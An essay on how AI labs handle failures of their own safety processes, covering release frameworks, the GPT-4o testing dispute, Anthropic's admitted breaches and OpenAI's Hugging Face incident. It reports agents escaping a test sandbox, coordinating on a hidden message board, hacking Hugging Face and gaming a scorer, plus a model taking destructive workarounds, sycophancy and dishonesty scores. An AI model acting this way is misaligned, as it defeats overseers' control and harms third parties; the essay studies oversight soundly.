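# What should happen when an AI lab admits that its own safety process failed

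## How a lab decides to release a model, and what counts as a failure of that process

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large general-purpose models, which are programs that can write text and computer code and carry out tasks for a user. Some of these abilities could help people do serious harm, for instance by making it easier to produce a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In the United States, a lab doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model to the public, so it makes the decision itself, mostly by rules it wrote.

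A lab sets out its rules for releasing a model in a safety framework, a published document that explains how the lab will test its models for severe risks and what it must do in response to the results. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

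A lab sometimes breaks its own rules for releasing a model, or follows them so hastily that they do little good. The lab, or someone inside it, may admit this when the model is already in use. To judge what should happen next, one has to understand how the release process is supposed to work.

### From test results to a release

A release decision is a lab's decision to let its own staff, a few selected customers or the public use a model. Staff are included because a capable model can do damage before any outsider uses it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed that summer's intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, makes the same point about developing and testing models internally.

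OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual order of steps. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

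Staff then run every covered model through automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, because this comes closer to what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Slower checks can follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

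A model that has crossed the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that has crossed the Critical threshold needs them during development too. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, or limiting who gets access. In a second document, the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and assess how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

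Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Company leadership also appoints the group's members. The board of directors is the main check on these decisions and can reverse them.

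The last step is to publish a report with the model, called a system card (some labs say "model card"). For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found in each category and why it went ahead, though it may redact or summarise.

OpenAI went through the early part of this sequence publicly in 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, the company had run more tests and was sure the rating applied. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The launch would therefore have to wait for stronger safeguards, which is how test results are supposed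 to affect a release.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the fuller account comes in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers all its models in public use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for deployment.

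The policy has also become looser. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has presented its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. It still binds itself to procedures, such as publishing the Risk Reports. But softer rules make it harder to say that the process failed, because a lab can only break rules it has made.

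### Process failure is not the same as harm

A process failure is a breach or breakdown of the procedure behind a release decision, even if no harm follows. A lab that skips its tests on a model that turns out to be harmless has still had a process failure. It was lucky, and skipping the tests again could lead to harm when the next model is more capable.

A careful lab can also release a model that later causes damage. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Its thresholds also cover only severe harm, so a release could break none of these rules and still cause a good deal of lesser harm.

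Anthropic makes this distinction in its policy. About once a year, it is to commission an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and the reviewers will look at compliance, "not substantive outcomes". This seems right. If harm were the test of failure, a lab would have nothing to answer for until someone got hurt, and nobody should wait for harms of this kind.

Most process failures are of one of these kinds:

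- Staff rush the safety tests or skip them, as people close to OpenAI said of the testing of its model GPT-4o in 2024.
- The tests are invalid, for example because the model behaves differently when it can tell a test from real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly common.
- The lab does not apply a safeguard that its own rules require, which is what critics accuse OpenAI of over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and what OpenAI disputes.
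- People see a warning and the release goes ahead anyway, as in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.
- The lab does not publish a report that it promised, or publishes it late, as with GPT-4o's risk scores.

Some of these failures are much easier to spot than others. Anyone can check whether a report exists. A test can be more or less rushed, and usually only insiders know how long it took. If a test is invalid, even the lab may not realize it, and may believe in good faith that it has followed every step.

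### Who admits the failure

Outsiders mostly depend on what labs and their staff disclose. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told The Washington Post in 2024 that there was no meaningful assurance that companies faithfully follow their internal policies. It therefore matters who admits a failure.

An acknowledged failure is one that the lab admits in its own name. This settles the basic fact, so the argument can move on to the remedy. When critics or journalists allege a failure and the lab disputes it, someone has to establish the facts first. Even accounts of a seemingly simple organisational change can conflict. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson then told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that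 assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

Admissions by anonymous staff fall somewhere in between. They may know far more than any outside critic, and they often have good reason to hide their names. But nobody can question them openly, and their statements do not commit the company to anything.

### The testing of GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o involved all of these difficulties. OpenAI released the model on May 13, 2024 to power its chatbot, ChatGPT. This was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The version in use at the time rated models' risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and barred release unless safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium or below. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously.

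The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date in May set by the company's leaders. The company sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The Post based its account on three sources, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation and whom it described only as familiar with the matter. The "we" suggests that the speaker was an insider, but their job is not public.

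A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a milder account, saying that a single week had been enough to complete the evaluations, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had anticipated the problem. In April the representative had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, whose job was to analyse the results, that there would be little time to do so, which is perhaps the most worrying detail.

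OpenAI admitted less. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held also said that OpenAI had tested extensively and initially withheld some multimedia features so that safety work could continue.

Nobody denied that the tests had taken a week, but people disagreed over whether a week was enough. This looks more like a breakdown than a breach, because the Post's account does not identify any written rule on the length of testing that OpenAI had broken. It was also not an acknowledged failure in the strict sense, since the company denied cutting corners, the team's representative conceded that the testing was squeezed, and only an unnamed person used the word "failed".

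The breach that anyone could document concerned OpenAI's promise to maintain a public scorecard with a risk level for each category. When GPT-4o launched, OpenAI said only that the model did not score above Medium in any category. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, a critical post from early August 2024, used archived copies of OpenAI's website to show that a "Risk Scorecard" section dated May 8 had appeared in late July. The section gave an overall rating of medium with no breakdown. The post objected above all to OpenAI's silence, and said that it "would probably be fine" for OpenAI to say it was behind schedule and explain its plan.

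OpenAI published the missing scores in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on August 8, five days after that post and 87 days after GPT-4o entered public use. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The results behind these ratings gave little cause for alarm. The model solved 19% of high-school-level hacking exercises and 1% of professional-level ones when allowed ten attempts at each. In 100 trials, it never completed the tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Its articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall.

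Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested the model, but only after the text version had been released. METR did not find it significantly better than the older GPT-4 at carrying out long tasks unaided, and Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming. *GPT-4o system card*, a commentary on the system card, welcomed such outside tests as better than nothing but said that testing before release would be much better. The model was therefore probably safe to release by the standards of OpenAI's framework, but the public had no way to check this for almost three months.

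OpenAI had begun to change its position on the schedule before the Post's article appeared. In a safety update eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches, and Held repeated the commitment in July. That commitment is hard to find in the rules that followed. The April 2025 framework sets no minimum testing period, and one of its stated reasons for relying on automated tests is that they suit a faster pace of releases.

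### What a remedy can aim at

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode with measures that served quite different purposes. A remedy for a process failure can have any of five aims.

One purpose of a remedy is to find out whether the model is safe, which poor testing leaves unknown. The work of METR and Apollo partly did this. Another is to limit how many people use the model, or what they use it for, until its safety is known. OpenAI held back some multimedia features but kept the text version on general release throughout. A remedy can also be meant to inform customers, governments and other users who relied on the decision, which OpenAI eventually did in the system card.

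The fourth aim is to deter repetition by penalizing the lab for a failure. Nothing in OpenAI's response served this aim, and a company is unlikely to punish itself. The last aim is to repair the process, as the promise of more testing time was meant to do. A measure that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. For example, a fine does not help anyone find out whether the model is dangerous, and a better timetable for the next launch does not protect people using the current model.

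## What labs' own rules say must follow a breach

Labs write much more in their safety frameworks about what they will do before a release than about what they will do if they break the framework. Anthropic has published one of the fuller procedures for handling a breach.

### Anthropic's procedure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. The breach procedure starts when a staff member reports, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one board member will receive it. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something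 might be a violation.

Anthropic promises to investigate reported breaches promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms a report, and to record what it found. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is involved in most of this process, approving decisions to develop or deploy models, handling reports that someone broke the rules, and making judgment calls about what the rules mean. Letting staff report to someone else is only a partial remedy, because the officer may still decide how to interpret the rule in question.

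A bigger gap is that the procedure doesn't specify any remedy for a model already in use. "Corrective action" could mean anything from amending a document to withdrawing the model. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It commits to delay in only two situations, neither of which is a breach of its own rules. Both involve models that can automate AI research. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else. In the other, every competitor with such models has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

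Some of the rules are also hard to break. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its Risk Reports, it promises either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. If a safeguard lapses and Anthropic discloses this in the next report, it has arguably kept that promise.

The roughly yearly outside review of procedural compliance could catch breaches that nobody reports. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, and no result appears to be public. The outside reviews that have been published do not assess compliance. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses whether part of Anthropic's risk analysis was sound. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication,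 although it made no redactions. Anthropic has since given a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### How the other labs compare

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a similar but shorter procedure. Any employee can report a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take proportionate corrective action if it confirms one. The framework does not specify what that action would be for a model already in use, or require the board to reconsider a release after a breach.

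Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks focused on dangerous models, and neither set out a comparable procedure for a breach of the framework itself. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide how to respond when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Meta said it would stop developing a model it rated critical risk, and would not release one it rated high risk, until it had reduced the risk. These rules are of little help when testing has failed, because a lab that skipped its tests may not know how to rate the model.

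xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, came closest to naming a remedy for a model in use. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it said that it would temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. The shutdown would last until the company had worked out a more targeted response. This is a real interim measure, but xAI would need evidence of danger to use it, and a breach of procedure often leaves a lab without good evidence either way.

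None of these companies lets an outsider make a binding finding that the company broke its own rules, but in California a lab can now face legal penalties for failing to follow its published framework.

### What Anthropic did after admitting failures

Anthropic has admitted process failures several times, and these cases give some idea of what corrective action means in practice. When it replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under that version and listed four shortfalls.

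| What went wrong | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. | It clarified the deadline and extended it to six months. |
| Staff replaced the test tasks named in the policy, which arguably required a change to the policy. | It removed the ambiguity from the policy. |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. | It began to track such gaps systematically. |
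| Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. | It replaced the margin with a more general requirement. |

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. This is easy to believe of the missed deadline, especially as the company said the extra days had improved the tests. The third shortfall is more worrying, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models' abilities by much, but it did not say it had rerun the tests.

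In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule, and it had reasons. The three-month deadline, for instance, had led teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly. Still, one of the two lessons the company drew, that its policies needed more flexibility, was convenient for a company that had broken them. The other was that it needed to track its own compliance better.

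The second admission concerned a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using it heavily, and a small group of customers also had access. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not believe the errors posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

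One of the training errors would be difficult to undo. Models like Mythos Preview write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers read it for signs of deception or sabotage. Reading it is less useful if the model has learned to write whatever reasoning earns a good score, so Anthropic tries to hide the reasoning from the programs that score the model during training. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model learns from its scores, a technical error let those programs see the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The affected episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already in public use.

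Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned, but thought it plausible that it had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. One test measures whether a model can carry out a hidden task without getting caught. In cases with long written reasoning, the success rate had risen from roughly zero for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That is still low, and the model's greater general ability might explain the rise, but the error damaged part of the evidence Anthropic would need to determine the cause.

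Anthropic also acknowledged that when it first let staff use Mythos Preview, it had not known how much risk the model posed. In early internal use, the model sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles, even when this could cause damage. In response, Anthropic changed the model by adding training exercises that penalized such behaviour, including destructive workarounds and attempts to gain extra access privileges. The company rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for its previous models, and kept using the model.

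Anthropic made a further admission in its second Risk Report, in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left its bioweapon filters off on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. The filters were off for eleven months before Anthropic noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its first Risk Report, in February, and it now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

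Publicly correcting an old risk rating is a useful remedy, and more labs should do it. Anyone who relied on the February rating can now see that it understated the risk, and why, though the correction doesn't undo the exposure.

The Next Web described a second incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and then confirmed the problem. Its breach procedure relies mainly on reports from staff, but staff will not always be the first to learn of a breach.

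### Fixing the gap or waiting

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues discuss a range of responses for a lab that discovers it is out of compliance. These range from fixing the gap while continuing development or deployment to delaying until the lab fully complies.

Carrying on costs the lab little money and spares its customers any disruption. If the gap is a missing document, this is probably the right choice. But the public bears any extra risk until the gap is fixed, and the lab loses its best incentive to finish quickly, because the model is already earning money and the staff have other work to do.

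Waiting for full compliance gives much better protection and a strong reason for the lab to follow the rules. But the delay can be out of proportion to the breach. A late report could hold up a safe and useful model while less careful competitors release theirs. A strict rule like this also discourages honesty, because if any confirmed breach stops the launch, everyone with a stake in the launch has a reason to argue that no breach occurred.

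Anthropic's own failures would call for different responses. The late tests of 2024 were complete before anyone could have objected to them, so a delay would have achieved nothing. The missing filters were a good case for stopping at once, because Anthropic could have suspended work on the contractor platforms without withdrawing its models from the public. The training error is harder to address because waiting does not remove what a model has learned, so full compliance would probably have meant repeating part of the training.

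It would make sense for a lab to delay a release by default when a gap in its safety process could conceal a severe risk, and to fix lesser gaps without delaying. Someone not responsible for the launch should decide which kind of gap it is. After a launch, the lab would have to restrict or withdraw the model to get the same protection.

### Changing the rule instead

These requirements assume that the lab admits the breach. A lab that writes its own rules can often avoid admitting a breach by reinterpreting the rule or replacing it.

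A numerical limit leaves less to interpret and is easy to check, but it is worth very little if the lab sets it where its current model already passes. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. That month xAI reported a rate of 43% for its model Grok 4. This was a pass, but few people would call a model honest if it lied in 43% of such cases.

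Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause is a more serious test of the objection, because the old rule, set out in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was demanding. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, which could leave the world less safe. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable for unilateral pauses in general, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep a model in use after skipping a test, since running the test might take only a few weeks.

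Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's new policy, has also written about the pressure the old one put on the company. If finding a model dangerous would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong motive to find the model safe, and they may not notice the effect on their judgment. A softer rule might therefore produce more candid risk assessments, but they would no longer oblige anyone to act.

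An episode from the last weeks of the old policy gives some support to this worry. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When it is unclear whether a rule applies, it seems good to do most of what the rule would require and spend less time arguing over whether it applies.

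The argument over thresholds has continued under the new policy. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of the point at which AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Under the revised definition, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final determination.

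Anthropic's board must approve each change to the company's rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic also publishes the new text with a log of the changes, which makes it hard to rewrite the rules quietly. But the new text can appear on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

A simple safeguard would be to judge every release by the rules in force when the lab made the decision. Anthropic did roughly this in October 2024, when it introduced a new policy and listed where it had fallen short of the old one. Labs could still correct a bad rule, but a release that broke the old rule would still count as a breach.

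A lab can also stop without a binding rule. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing AI development enough to do it safely, though he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Existing models remain in use. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can also decide when it ends.

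## Investigating what went wrong, and who should do it

In their frameworks, labs promise to investigate breaches of their rules, but they say little about who should investigate, how long it should take or what the public should learn. Aviation and nuclear power settled these questions decades ago, in different ways. An airline does not lead the official investigation of its own crash, while a nuclear plant investigates its own faults.

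### Air crashes and reactor faults

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international civil aviation treaty. The annex requires each country to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who might interfere. The regulator can't run the investigation because it may share responsibility for the accident, for example if it approved an unsafe design. The investigators control the inquiry and have unrestricted access to the wreckage, the flight recorders and other evidence.

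The sole objective of air accident investigations is to prevent accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". A court or regulator can still punish someone, but in separate proceedings. Pilots and mechanics who fear punishment have good reason to hide mistakes that other pilots and mechanics need to hear about.

The annex also sets a timetable. After an accident to a larger aircraft, investigators send the other countries involved a preliminary report within 30 days. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If they can't, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

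In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is a federal agency separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, and it can subpoena evidence. Airlines and manufacturers usually take part in its investigations as "parties", because they know their aircraft better than the board does. They help to gather facts and can propose findings, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. The parties have a conflict of interest, but the board decides who takes part and can remove a party that breaks the rules. The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

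American nuclear plants have so many small faults that no outside agency could investigate them all, so federal regulations give that duty to the plant's operator. Under Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the operator must promptly find and correct any condition that harms quality. If the condition is significant, the operator must also determine its cause, act to "preclude repetition", and report all this to the appropriate levels of management. If a cracked pipe is a significant condition, for example, the operator must find out why it cracked as well as replace it.

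An operator investigating itself might prefer to blame a problem that costs little to fix, and the rules are meant to guard against this. The same appendix requires that the people who check quality be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at the plants to review how the operator finds and fixes problems, and it can cite the operator for a violation.

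A lab could reasonably investigate ordinary failures itself, under supervision, and leave severe ones to outsiders. But it is hard to tell which kind a failure is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI treated a severe problem as an ordinary one for several weeks.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a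 smaller part.

The decisions that went wrong were to let a test continue and later to restart it. As in a bad product launch, people in the company had seen signs of trouble, but the work went on.

The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. In May, some of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and could reach the internet through it. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

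- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and noticed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
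- **July 4 and 5:** Heavy use by the agents knocked out Artifactory late on July 4. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **July 7:** OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the route it knew about. It resumed the tests.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw and set up a new message board.
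- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **July 16 and 17:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19 to 21:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led staff to investigate. On July 20 they connected it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI told the public.

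By the nuclear standard, the response on July 5 was inadequate. Responders quickly corrected the fault they had found but did not establish why agents were attacking Artifactory. OpenAI later concluded that many of the agents had been working on tasks that were probably impossible, and that they rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's records, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Blocking one route left the agents working on the same tasks, and they found another route in about a day.

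OpenAI already had much of the information it needed. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. If someone had put the three observations together, it would have been hard to call the problem a software fault.

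Waiting probably made the model worse, too. OpenAI kept training the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for exploiting its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. Closing off the environment might have been enough in May, but by July part of the problem may have been in the model itself.

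### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI was much quicker to inform the public than to notice the intrusion. It published its first account one day after linking its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, added two updates the following week, and spoke at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. It published a 37-page technical report on August 26, 36 days after the first disclosure. By comparison, aviation investigators often take a year or more to publish a final report.

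Because OpenAI published early, some of what it said needed correction. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as a "pre-release model", which suggested that it was about to go on sale. A week later, the company explained that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. Such errors seem acceptable for the sake of publishing quickly, as long as the company corrects them openly, as OpenAI did here.

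The company also admitted a process failure, though it was inconsistent about how much to admit. In its blog post of August 26, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits that staff ought to have acted. In the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have", which concedes only that staff had the chance. But the blog post also acknowledges a failure when it says that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to early warnings, and passed them on, contributed to the incident.

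In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially none of the staff's reasoning. He concluded that a team had seen the message board in late May and decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI's account supports only part of this conclusion. It establishes that the team saw the activity and that certain leaders did not know of it in July, but not whether anyone tried to report it.

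The June decision is just as unclear, because OpenAI gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons. Those reasons may have been sensible, since an agent scanning a network during a hacking test could easily look like a sign that the test is working. If that is why they let it continue, responders should be taught the difference, but if they did not want to lose an expensive run, someone else should make the decision. An accident investigator would interview the staff to find out, without needing to name or blame them. OpenAI named nobody, as a no-blame review would, but it also left out the decisions.

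Some delays are also unexplained. Artifactory failed late on July 4, but according to OpenAI's timeline, responders didn't open a security incident until the evening of July 5 (UTC). The July 4 public holiday in the United States may be the whole explanation, but OpenAI doesn't say.

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that the company did not respond to Fortune's question about this. The security expert Jake Williams said in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory and still did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. Williams called this "nothing short of negligence". Another expert, Jessica Hebenstreit, was glad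 OpenAI had published the report but thought it offered other companies little practical advice.

OpenAI's main answer is that the early signals are clearer in hindsight, and that its technical report was about technical lessons. It says it is still reviewing how staff handle such incidents. It concedes that the programs it uses to monitor its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, but calculates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one.

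### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

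The three were open about their terms. OpenAI chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13, and they agreed with the company on seven questions. Most were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out the events of May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how the company had investigated the problem and planned to fix it.

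OpenAI gave little account of its staff's decisions, and the outside investigators had no mandate to examine them. The May warnings fell outside the period the investigators covered, and they were not asked how OpenAI handled the warnings in June and July. An aviation authority would not let an airline exclude its pilots' decisions from a crash investigation.

Within its limits, the review was useful. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's August 26 blog post gave a similar explanation, but the company's technical report still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for preventing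 a repeat, because storing the answers more securely would not stop an agent that can already produce them.

The review also filled part of the gap Forlini had noticed. The agents' instructions clearly limited them to exploiting one particular flaw in the target program, so the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

The fuller version of the report, which METR (2026) published on its website, shows how much the findings depended on access. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, because the first data had gaps. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's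 systems themselves or question the research model.

Nobody could have read that much material in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found that the model made errors and judged the agents it was studying too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also think they could not have done the job in that time without AI. Future investigators will probably face the same problem, and they would do well to insist on using a model from a different company.

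OpenAI could remove any information from the report that was not already public. The authors state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so they could not check it.

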